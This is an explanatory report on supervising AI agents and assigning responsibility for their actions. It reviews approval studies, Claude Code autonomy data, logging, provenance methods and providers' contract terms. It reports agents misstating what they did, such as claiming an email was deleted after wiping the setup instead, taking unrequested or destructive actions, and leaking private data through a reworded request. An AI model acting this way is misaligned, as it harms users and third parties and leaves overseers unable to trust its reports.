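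| Power to refuse | Met, since she can cancel at no cost | Doubtful if her manager has promised the release to a customer |
| Action can still be stopped | Met until the order goes out | Met for the merge, but not for what the agent has already done |

Shi and DiFranzo point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) that a review before merging comes too late if the agent's tests have already called outside services or one of its commands has exposed a secret.

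An approval can be oversight of some details of an action but not others. A user who approves the purchase of a $195 printer can easily catch a wrong price, but she is unlikely to notice that the printer won't work with her laptop if the order screen doesn't mention compatibility. The log would show the same click in both cases, so anyone who relies on it to blame her should first check what the screen showed.

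### What people miss when they check an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, that used a Microsoft agent that browses the web. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions.

In the first study, employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed this, but none got the right answer.

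Adding a pizza to a basket went much better, with one failure in nine attempts. In that attempt, the participant also wanted two side dishes and believed the agent's log entry that it had added three items, but the basket held only two. The $260 printer is more like the pizza than the aquarium, because the user can check the total at a glance. An assumption hidden in a comparison of ten printers would be much harder to find.

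The second study compared ways of summarizing the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, which may explain some of the gap. Several people who accepted wrong answers said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

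The researchers then built a new interface around the checklist. They report its effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Participants took less time to find errors (−0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With 12 people these estimates are rough, but they raise the concern that a company could redesign its approval screen and get faster, more confident approvals without catching more mistakes.

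Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a different kind of failure, in which the agent does something nobody asked for. 113 US residents who didn't work in software each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

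One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, including all seven that went too far. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money.

| Permission design | Participants | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
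| Person decides on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| AI model flags some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person sets standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Even the 34 people who decided on every action let through about 40% of the unrequested ones, and 11 of them bought the lounge pass. They averaged 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

The people who wrote their own rules did worst. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rule writers and the group with the AI model was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. All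 three groups reported a high sense of control.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that decided on every action, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But Yan had asked participants beforehand which actions an assistant should never take. In the group with standing rules, participants were prompted to approve 56 of the actions they had ruled out, and they approved 24 of them.

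The simulation used no real money, and people might be more careful with their own. Yan also added participants to the group with standing rules after random assignment had ended. Without those added participants, the gap between that group and the people who decided on every action was similar, at 25 points.

Manipulative website design can also undermine supervision. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested agents and people on 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as boxes ticked in advance. The agents often missed the manipulation, and some noticed it but carried on to finish the task. Adding a human supervisor helped, but supervising took mental effort and narrowed people's attention. A user watching the printer's price might not notice that her agent has left a box ticked for a monthly ink subscription.

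### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, thinks it is real and doubts that having people click "OK" every few steps produces safe behaviour. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove fatigue, because most of the agent's proposals may have deserved approval.

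Yan's results don't fit a simple account of fatigue either. The group that answered 18 prompts blocked the most, whereas fatigue should have made it the least careful. A session of a few minutes is probably too short to reproduce the fatigue of a working week, but the results do suggest that showing people fewer prompts won't necessarily make them read each one more carefully.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. The participant who believed the agent's log instead of looking in the basket showed this bias.

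The two problems need different remedies. For fatigue, Shi and DiFranzo recommend concentrating attention on actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, such as placing the order. To counter automation bias, the approval screen should show evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the shop's own total.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Experiments show what people miss in sessions of an hour or less. The largest source on behaviour over months is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's developer interface.

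Among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning the user approved nothing by hand. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

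Anthropic also found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic adds that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

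Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. Its own staff's use of Claude Code offers some support for this. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

A more sceptical reading is that experienced users check less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* observes that even they let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. Interruptions would probably also rise somewhat if attention stayed the same, because a user who approves every step can stop a bad action by refusing the prompt, but once she turns prompts off, she has to interrupt. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder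 tasks, which need more correction.

The people who reached 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, which could explain part of the difference. The sample covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Claude Code still asked for approval by default then, so a new user's first sessions would look different today.

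Choosing between the two readings requires knowing how many harmful actions each group let through, which the study didn't measure. Anthropic's reading is plausible for programming, where a developer can test the result and undo most changes. It is less plausible for the printer, because the agent places the order in a single step, leaving nothing to interrupt afterward.

There is less data on other agents. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the developer interface, people appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. But Anthropic can't see what its customers do after a call, so it may have missed some reviews.

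Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) adds evidence about competence from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A typical prompt from an expert set off 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Novices' sessions reached a verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task.

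This fits the idea that people who know their subject can safely hand over longer stretches of work. But Claude rated each user's expertise partly by what she asked it to verify and whether she corrected it, so the rating already included good supervision. Finishing a task also doesn't show that the user would have caught a harmful action along the way. The division of decisions also affects blame, since it is fairer to hold a developer responsible for what she asked the agent to build than for every command the agent chose.

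### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where blame falls on the nearest person, who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the operator's expense.

The developer who reviews the 3,000 lines is in this position. If the release deletes customers' records, the log will show her name beside the approval, but probably not that her manager gave her only an afternoon for the review. A contract that requires the customer to check the agent's output can have the same effect, since it assigns the checking without providing the time or knowledge to do it.

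Under this idea, the person who clicked can still be at fault. If the screen clearly showed $260 and the user approved it without looking, she had everything she needed to prevent the loss. But if a badly built approval queue showed a manager $0, the blame belongs to whoever built the queue. The five conditions help to separate these cases, because when one fails, we can identify who could have met it. The host's maker, for example, controls what the screen shows, and an employer controls how much time a reviewer has.

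### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe a case in which it isn't enough to look for a better person to blame. Their subject is code that agents write and people approve. Somebody has authority over a decision if she has the formal right to make it, and capacity if she can understand it well enough, in the time available, to answer for it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision $D$ has taken effect and no person or other entity $E$ had both:

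$$\text{Vacuum}(D) \iff \text{Occurred}(D) \wedge \forall E\; \neg\big(\text{Authority}(E,D) \wedge \text{Capacity}(E,D)\big)$$

They argue that such vacuums follow from scale, even when everyone follows the rules:

1. Agents produce changes at a rate $G$, and a reviewer can properly check them at a rate $H$.
2. A company can raise $G$ by running more agents, while $H$ grows at best in line with the number of reviewers.
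3. Once $G$ exceeds $H$ by a large enough factor, the time for each change falls below the minimum needed to understand it.
4. The reviewer then relies on substitutes such as a row of passed tests, but her approval looks the same in the record.
5. She has authority without capacity, and nobody else has both.

Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to understand a change and has six hours a day for reviews, so she can check 12 changes a day. If the agents produce 60 a day, she has six minutes for each.

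Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that adding automated tests makes matters worse, because reviewers look at the test results instead of the code. They present no data for this, and their examples are schematic. Tests might equally free reviewers to concentrate on what the tests don't cover. An automated check can also prevent harm even if nobody understands the change, as the comparison of $260 with $200 does.

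The third step is the weakest. A reviewer with 60 changes could study 12 properly and leave the other 48 unmerged. She needs to rush only if she has to approve all 60, and Romanchuk and Bondar do assume pressure for speed. They also assume that each change needs its own human approval, that responsibility attaches to individual changes and that nobody is responsible for the batch as a whole. The vacuum therefore depends on how the company organises the work as well as on the limits of human attention.

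A manager or company that assigns one reviewer to agents producing 60 changes a day has authority over that arrangement and can easily work out that the reviews will be superficial. Even if nobody understands a particular change, the manager or company knows, or should know, that changes will go out without proper review. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes a related argument that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately rather than let its capability determine it.

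Romanchuk and Bondar partly accept this. They give companies three options:

- slow the agents to a rate that people can check
- make someone responsible for a whole batch or system
- let software approve the changes and treat the results as the organisation's liability

Their argument still supports the narrower but useful conclusion that a company can't run agents at this speed and also claim that its reviewer understood each change.

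Making someone responsible for a batch works only if he has the means to do the job. He would need error rates, samples of the changes to study closely and the power to slow the agents down. Without that power, even with a more senior title, he would be another crumple zone, taking the blame for errors he had little control over.

### When someone else is harmed

Even an approval that meets all five conditions covers only the interests of the person who gives it. Suppose the office has money for one more printer, and the agent proposes cancelling a colleague's pending order so that it can order one for the user. The user understands the proposal and approves it, but the colleague finds out only when her printer doesn't arrive.

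Shi and DiFranzo stress that the person who gives permission may not be the one who needs a remedy. Their examples include an agent that cancels another passenger's travel and one that changes a colleague's code. They asked how much public documents reveal about the controls around an agent, including any way for people like that passenger or colleague to object.

The sample consists of 63 documents published since 2020, of which 46 are research papers and the rest are mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. It includes only documents with enough detail to analyse, so it doesn't represent the whole field. One main coder recorded whether each document clearly described a given function, partly described it, left it unclear or showed that it was missing.

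| Function | Documents that clearly describe it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action and have it reviewed | 1 |

The single document in the last row was about the design of AI systems that people can contest, not about a working agent.

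These counts don't show that products lack such controls, and they don't measure how often agents harm third parties. Many more documents partly described the controls, including 40 for checks before an action and 28 for ways to challenge an action. A research paper about an agent's skill at web tasks also has little reason to describe a complaints procedure. No second coder independently checked the classifications.

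The audit describes fairly well what an outsider can find out, and the colleague without a printer is an outsider. To complain, she would need to know that an agent had cancelled her order, who had instructed it, and which organisation could restore the order. The user's approval gives her none of this.

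## How are each party's role and actions written down?

The colleague whose printer never arrived needs to know who is responsible for the employer's agent. Somebody should have written that down before the agent started work. She also needs records, made at the time, that show the agent cancelled her order and who told it to.

### A responsibility chart for the printer

A responsibility chart lists the steps of a job and names who does each one, who approves it and who answers for it. Managers often use a version called RACI, short for "responsible, accountable, consulted, informed". In RACI, "responsible" means doing the work, which software can do, and "accountable" means answering for it, which software can't. For the workplace purchase, a short chart might look like this:

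| Step | Does the work | Approves | Answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the $200 limit | User | Nobody | User |
| Choose a printer within the limit | Agent | Nobody | Agent provider |
| Compare the total with $200 | Host's software | Nobody | Host's maker |
| Show the manager the model and total | Host's software | Nobody | Host's maker |
| Place the order | Agent, through the host | Manager, if over $150 | Employer |
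| Deliver the printer ordered | Shop | Nobody | Shop |

The agent does much of the work but never appears in the last column. The third row is the most likely to cause an argument. An employer can write in its chart that the host's maker must compare the total with $200, but that alone doesn't give the maker a duty to do so.

The chart also doesn't show whether people have the means to do their part. The manager may have fifty orders to approve before lunch, for example, and too little time to check each one. The chart lists who answers for each step, but not who may question them or what happens if their answer is poor. Bovens's definition of accountability requires both.

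### Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains how an organisation might draw up such a chart. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA first published the framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

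IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It suggests dividing the work within an organisation among four groups. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents. Security teams set minimum protections and try to break the agents, and users follow the rules and report faults.

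The accounting firm PwC supplied a worked example from its Singapore office, which built an application that uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and for ensuring suitable human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, and the team that built the application maintains it and watches for changes in the underlying model. The people who use the drafts check and approve them.

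This division makes sense for a first draft that somebody will read anyway. But if a reviewer misses an invented figure, the chart makes both her and the use case owner responsible, since the owner was supposed to ensure that the oversight worked. Deciding between them would require knowing how much time and expertise the reviewer had, which the allocation doesn't record.

The framework gives less guidance on dividing responsibility between companies. It lists model developers, platform providers, system providers, tool providers, deployers and users, but leaves the division of duties to their contracts. If the contracts leave gaps, IMDA advises the deploying organisation to reconsider whether it can tolerate the risk.

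IMDA also wants organisations to give users the name of a human contact in case an agent malfunctions. That would help the user but not the colleague, who never used the agent. A less helpful suggestion is to ask users to double-check all the information an agent provides, which could turn them into moral crumple zones, people blamed for failures they had little control over.

### What developers disclose

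To fill in the agent provider's rows, the employer needs to know how the agent works and how well it has been tested. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information about 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025. They looked for 45 facts about each agent, such as who develops it, when it asks for approval and how to stop it.

They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Safety fields were empty much more often, at 135 of 240. Enterprise agents had 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents, so an employer choosing a workplace agent will find the least safety information. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in one.

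Some developers publish a system card, a report on a system's tests and safeguards. Only four of the 30 agents had a card about the agent itself rather than its underlying model, though a case study in the same paper counts two. The difference matters when buying the printer, because a model might stay within a $200 limit in a test conversation but overspend as an agent after a shop reports that the first-choice printer is out of stock.

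An empty field means Staufer and colleagues found no public information, not that the company did no testing. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments. Unlike a woman buying one printer, a large customer can also ask for private documents.

Even a complete system card describes the product as the developer ships it. HubSpot, for example, lets businesses build their own agents from templates. Its agents require approval for actions by default, but those that start automatically can run without approval. HubSpot can't document whether a particular business left approval on, and the business can't inspect the model, so each knows only part of how the finished agent works.

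### What to record while the agent works

An investigation of the $260 order would need at least these entries:

| Entry | In the printer purchase | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's own words, including "at most $200" | A summary might drop the limit |
| Permission relied on | Her access token or signed mandate, and the $150 rule | It shows what the agent was allowed to do |
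| Identity and version | The agent, its model and its standing instructions that day | The provider may change them before she complains |
| Each action | A $190 order, an out-of-stock error, a $260 order | It shows where the purchase went wrong |
| Each approval | Who approved, when, and the screen that person saw | A click doesn't show that she saw the total |
| Result | The shop's confirmation and the amount charged | The agent's own report may be wrong |

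IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique, verifiable identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The organisation should also record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. Otherwise, a printer the agent ordered for the user might look the same in the log as one it ordered to restock the office.

The last row needs evidence from outside the agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent claimed to have deleted an email containing a secret, but it had wiped its own email setup instead, and its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. A log based on the agent's report would have recorded the deletion as successful.

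The agents in that study could also edit their own instructions and memory files, so an agent's notes about itself are poor evidence. IMDA advises keeping logs so that no one can delete the record of a failure.

Users often don't get a detailed record of what an agent did. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents they examined provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and six showed summarized reasoning without details of the tools they used. For many enterprise agents, it was unclear from public documents whether customers could monitor individual runs at all.

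### Matching the logs of three companies

Suppose the host, the agent provider and the shop have kept accurate logs. The host's log contains the user's request and two orders, the first of which failed. The provider's log contains calls to the model under the host's business account, but not the user's name. The shop's log contains one $260 order from the user's account.

These logs may be hard to match. The companies' clocks may differ, a repeated request may appear twice in one log and once in another, and a colleague's agent may have ordered the same printer a minute earlier. An investigator might be unable to tell which call to the model produced the user's order.

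The companies may also have no agreed record of what passed between them. The host's maker might claim that it sent the $200 limit in a note with the order, while the shop claims that no note arrived. If the host logs only what it tried to send and the shop logs only the orders it accepted, the logs are consistent with either account.

A shared identifier solves the matching problem. The host creates a random code when the user makes her request and attaches it to every later message. Each company stores the code with its own entries, so an investigator can collect all the entries with that code and put them in order. Engineers already trace requests this way through a single company's software, and IMDA mentions a common standard for it, OpenTelemetry. Tracing across companies is harder because each one has to accept, keep and pass on a code that somebody else created. If the agent gives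 part of the job to a second agent, that agent also has to pass the code on, or investigators can't use it to trace the later steps.

Anybody can copy the code, so it doesn't prove who sent a message, but a digital signature can. ChatGPT's agent signed each request it sent to a website, so the site could check the signature against a key OpenAI published. It was the only one of the 30 agents in the index to do this, and OpenAI has reportedly replaced it since. Six others used browser labels resembling Chrome's, which made their visits look like a person's.

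A signature on the order would show what the host sent, but only if the shop kept the message. To settle the argument about the missing note, the shop would also have to return a signed receipt listing what it received. Together, the code, the signature and the receipt would show that a $260 order went out and whether the $200 limit went with it, but not whether the shop had a duty to read the limit.

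### Turning a trace into shares of responsibility

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* proposes a method for getting from such records to each party's share. "Provenance" here means a record of how an outcome came about, detailed enough to trace it back to the people behind each component. The method has five steps:

1. List the parties and the components each one built, runs or maintains.
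2. Record the run as a sequence of situations and actions.
3. For each party, estimate how much its conduct raised the chance of the harm.
4. Ask whether a reasonably informed party in that role should have foreseen the harm. If not, its share is zero.
5. Divide responsibility among the remaining parties in proportion to their contributions, and assign anything left over to institutions, such as standards bodies, that could have closed the gap and didn't.

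The third step compares what happened with what would probably have happened otherwise. Call the recorded run $R$, and let $R'$ be the same run without one party's relevant decisions. If $H$ is the harm, that party's causal contribution $C$ is the difference between two probabilities:

$$C = P(H \mid R) - P(H \mid R')$$

Suppose the agent had an 80% chance of overspending as things stood. The figures below are invented and assume that institutions bear none of the responsibility.

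| Party | What changes in the comparison | New chance of overspending | Causal contribution | Foreseeable? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's maker | Its software compares the total with $200 | 0% | 0.8 | Yes | 57% |
| Agent provider | Its agent rereads the limit before ordering | 20% | 0.6 | Yes | 43% |
| Shop | It has the $190 printer in stock | 10% | 0.7 | No | 0% |
| User | She states her limit twice | 80% | 0 | Yes | 0% |

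The shop contributed more than the agent provider, but it bears no responsibility because it couldn't have known that running out of one printer would lead an agent to overspend. This seems right, but the result depends heavily on the foreseeability step. If somebody decided that shops ought to expect agents to behave this way, the shop would get a third of the responsibility without any change in the record.

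The formula works poorly when two failures are each enough to cause the harm. If two price-comparison plug-ins both report $260 as $160, correcting only one changes nothing. Each therefore has a causal contribution of zero, so the formula assigns no responsibility to either firm and all of it to institutions. The method also doesn't set the size of the institutions' share in ordinary cases, so somebody has to choose it.

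A further calculation splits each party's responsibility into dimensions, such as regulation, technical standards and everyday practice, and gives each dimension a weight. Under the paper's proposal, the parties would set these weights before deployment, in a document that also lists each party's obligations. That document is much like a responsibility chart, so the method can't make up for the lack of one.

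### The WebArena example

The paper tests part of this on WebArena, the set of web tasks mentioned earlier. The researchers trained a monitor to read an agent's steps during a run and estimate the risk that the run would soon fail. They then simplified the monitor into a small set of states that a person can read. On WebArena and three other sets of tasks, the trained monitors detected approaching failure better than random scoring or a language model not trained on the task.

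In one warning state, the agent had typed a poorly chosen search, such as "CMU". This state had a failure risk of 0.510 and typically appeared a quarter of the way through a run. In another, the agent had left the site and opened Google. That state had a risk of 0.434 and appeared about 40% of the way through. For comparison, a search that suited the task had a risk of 0.038.

The paper then connects these states to parties. It attributes the poor search to the developer of the agent's search skill, who failed to limit what to retrieve, and the visit to Google to the platform operator, who failed to restrict navigation. It also assigns some responsibility to the agent's developer for not testing the components together, but it doesn't calculate anyone's share.

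| Question | How the example answers it |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | From the record: it opened a new tab and went to Google |
| How risky is that state? | By measurement: a failure risk of 0.434 |
| How much did the platform operator's conduct raise the risk? | Not measured |
| Should the operator have restricted navigation? | By assertion |
| How much does each kind of failing count? | Left for people to decide before deployment |

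The measured risk differs from the causal contribution in the formula because an agent may open Google when a task is hard, and then fail because the task is hard. Stopping it from leaving the site might make no difference, or might make failure more likely. To find out, the researchers would have to run the same tasks many times with and without the restriction. The paper lists such replays among the ways to approximate causal contribution. In the printer case, someone could replay the order with and without the price check if the log had recorded which version of the agent was used and what the shop replied.

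A web task can also fail without harming anyone, so even a good estimate of failure would not measure damage.

The last two rows would remain matters of judgement no matter how good the measurements became. Giving everyday practice more weight than regulation would shift responsibility from the platform operator to the skill's developer, even if the trace stayed the same. The paper argues that writing the weights down at least makes such disagreements visible, which is a good reason to do it. But the calculated share can be no fairer than the process that set the weights, and a large platform may be able to dictate them to a small developer.

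### When the record is complete and the answer still isn't

*Agents of Chaos* is an unusual test because the researchers had nearly everything an investigator could want. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave in a laboratory. The agents had email accounts, chat channels, lasting memory and command-line access. Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled where it ran, so one person was both its main user and its deployer. Other people could also message it. The study reports eleven main cases and was meant to show that such failures can happen, not how often they do.

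The agent that wiped its email setup did so for a woman who was not its owner. She had told it a secret and then pressed it to delete the message. It had no tool for deleting single emails, so it offered to reset the whole account, asked her to confirm, and went ahead after she approved twice. The log therefore contains a clear request and two approvals, all from a person with no authority over the account. An approval entry needs to show both the approver's name and what she was entitled to decide.

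In another case, an agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in its (fictional) owner's email, but when the requester asked for the full email instead, the agent provided it with the number included. The paper leaves open whether the requester is responsible or whoever created the agent without better safeguards.

The researchers knew who had typed every message and could read the conversations in full, but they had no agreed rule about what each party owed the others. In the email case, the requester pushed for the deletion, and the owner had given the agent broad access without a tool for the simple version of the job. The maker of the agent software could perhaps have made it check with the owner first. More detailed logs would help describe these contributions but wouldn't provide a way to rank them.

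### Whose privacy, and whose evidence?

A full record of the printer purchase could contain the user's conversation, her address and screenshots of her past orders. An agent can leak anything it can search. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and then the contents of nine, none of which concerned him.

Detailed logs can also reveal a privacy problem. Google and Singapore's government tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance, and it often included personal details that the application didn't need. According to IMDA, the testers read the agent's logged reasoning and found that the agent sometimes considered these details relevant or assumed it had to pass on all the information it had. This allowed them to write better instructions. The log presumably contained the unneeded personal details too.

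It helps to store the evidence separately from the sensitive data. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses a payroll agent that works with reference codes while salaries and bank details stay in a protected part of the hardware. Each step goes into a ledger that nobody can alter. For the printer purchase, a permanent record might need only the time, the limit, the total, the shared identifier and a hash of the approval screen. The host could keep the conversation under tighter control and delete it once the period for returns and disputes has passed.

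Reviewers have privacy interests too. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, and looking for people whose decisions differ from the norm. This could reveal that a manager approves every order in two seconds. But if her employer sent her fifty orders before lunch, the log should also include that number, so that it shows why she rushed.

Each company has a similar reason to keep records that favor itself. The host's maker might log "user approved" without saving the screen the user saw, which may not have shown the total. The shop might save the order but not the hidden text in its listing that led the agent to the $260 printer. A ledger that nobody can alter prevents a company from removing an entry later, but the company can still choose not to record something in the first place.

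A few measures would make this harder. The parties could agree on the required entries before the agent starts work, and give the user her own copy. The shared identifier would expose some contradictions, such as a message that appears in only one company's log. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* proposes judging each party by what it should reasonably have known, so a company can't avoid responsibility by keeping poor records and then claiming ignorance. Under that rule, a host's maker that saved no approval screens would be held responsible as if it knew what they showed.

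The colleague without a printer needs very little of this. She could object if she received a notice that listed when the order was cancelled, which department's agent cancelled it, and the name of somebody who can restore it. The notice wouldn't have to include anything the user typed.

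## How do the contracts divide responsibility?

If the user asked the company that makes the chat application to repay the extra $60, the company's lawyers would first look at the terms of service. She accepted those terms when she opened her account, probably without reading them.

### Ownership comes with responsibility

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Two researchers independently read the documents (last accessed in February 2026) for clauses on ownership, liability, data and delegated use.

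Providers usually give the user whatever rights they have in the output and make her responsible for checking it and for the consequences of using it. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, assign her the output and require her to evaluate its accuracy. The contracts treat delegating work as just another way of using the software, so a developer whose agent rewrites 3,000 lines overnight has the same responsibility as one who accepts a single suggested line.

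Anthropic's consumer terms explicitly cover agents' actions, defining "Actions" to include manipulating software and interacting with other systems. But the user accepts the risk of those actions, so the user still bears the loss.

Treude slightly overstates the case in calling the pattern consistent across the nine providers. The Amazon document in the sample is a 2023 service level agreement, and the findings quote nothing from it. Farrag and Saber, whose study of approval controls also covers contracts, found that Replit disclaims responsibility for accuracy without giving the user a duty to check. That difference could matter in a dispute. The disclaimer helps Replit avoid paying, but a duty to check would also let it accuse the user of breaking the contract.

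The terms vary more on data. Replit's terms let it train models on content that users publish in public apps, and OpenAI's consumer terms let it use consumers' content to improve its services. Anthropic's business terms forbid training on customers' content.

Treude also notes that products rarely show users these duties on screen. A user who taps "approve" on a printer order may not know that she has also agreed to verify the agent's work.

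### What the provider will pay for

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses when an outsider brings a claim. A liability cap is the most that one party to a contract has to pay the other. The table draws on Treude, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's *Business Terms* and, for Google, the trade publication Reworked.

| Terms | What the customer takes on | What the provider takes on |
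|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | The risk of using the service, including its actions | Damages up to $100 or the amount she paid, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, business | Evaluating outputs; covering claims about its inputs or its breaches of the usage policy | Covering claims that paid use infringes intellectual property; otherwise damages up to 12 months' fees |
| OpenAI, business | Sole responsibility for using and evaluating outputs | Covering some claims about outputs, unless the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features |
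| Google, business | Responsibility for how it uses or acts on outputs | Damages typically capped at 12 months' fees |
| Replit | Covering Replit's losses from her use of the platform | No responsibility for accuracy |

Loyal Agents, a survey of four consumer products including ChatGPT and Claude, found that the paid versions allocate risk in largely the same way as the free ones.

Suppose an employer pays Anthropic $1,000 a month, and its agent buys forty printers at $260 each instead of $200. The $2,400 overspend is well below the $12,000 cap. If the agent deletes a customer database and the employer loses $500,000 in sales, the terms exclude lost revenue and data altogether, so the cap hardly matters. For the woman who buys one printer at home, the extra $60 is below even the $100 cap. But she used the service at her own risk, so she would struggle to show that Anthropic owes her anything.

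Anthropic's indemnity wouldn't cover any of these losses, because it applies only to intellectual property. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others had begun offering similar protection by the end of 2023, though generally not to users of free versions. Customers couldn't inspect the training data, so they had good reason to want the provider to cover the risk of infringement. They also can't inspect an agent's training to predict how it will spend money, but providers haven't made a comparable promise about purchases.

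The business customer's own indemnity can be more expensive. Anthropic's contract caps both sides' liability, but the cap doesn't apply to indemnities. Since November 12, 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has required human oversight of high-impact decisions about people, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). If an employer let an agent make such decisions alone and someone sued Anthropic over them, the employer could have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any judgment, with no cap.

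### The "solely responsible" clause

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) warns that one large provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. It doesn't name the provider, but the wording matches Meta's Commercial Terms, which National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes at greater length. Meta set the terms to take effect on October 30, 2026.

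Meta's terms for business use of its products, such as advertising, Facebook pages and WhatsApp Business accounts, include a clause warning that AI features may make mistakes. Under that clause, customers "assume any and all risks" from the features and their output. The clause isn't specifically about autonomous agents, but Meta's separate Business AI Terms are. Those terms require customers to indemnify Meta against claims arising from its Business Agents.

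Suppose the printer shop uses one of these agents on WhatsApp, and the agent promises the user a refund that the shop doesn't offer. Meta built and controls the model, and the shop can see very little of how it works. Yet the shop may have to settle the user's complaint and pay for Meta's defence if she makes a claim against Meta. The shop can't negotiate these terms, because Meta treats continued use of its products as acceptance, and the only opt-out concerns arbitration.

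Dickinson Wright's summary is fair, but Meta isn't unusual. OpenAI's business terms also make the customer "solely responsible" for all use of outputs and for evaluating them. Anthropic's equivalent clause leaves out "solely" and requires the customer to evaluate outputs "before using or sharing" them. A customer can meet that requirement with a draft report, but an agent that places an order without asking for approval has used its output before anyone can evaluate it.

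### One customer, several contracts

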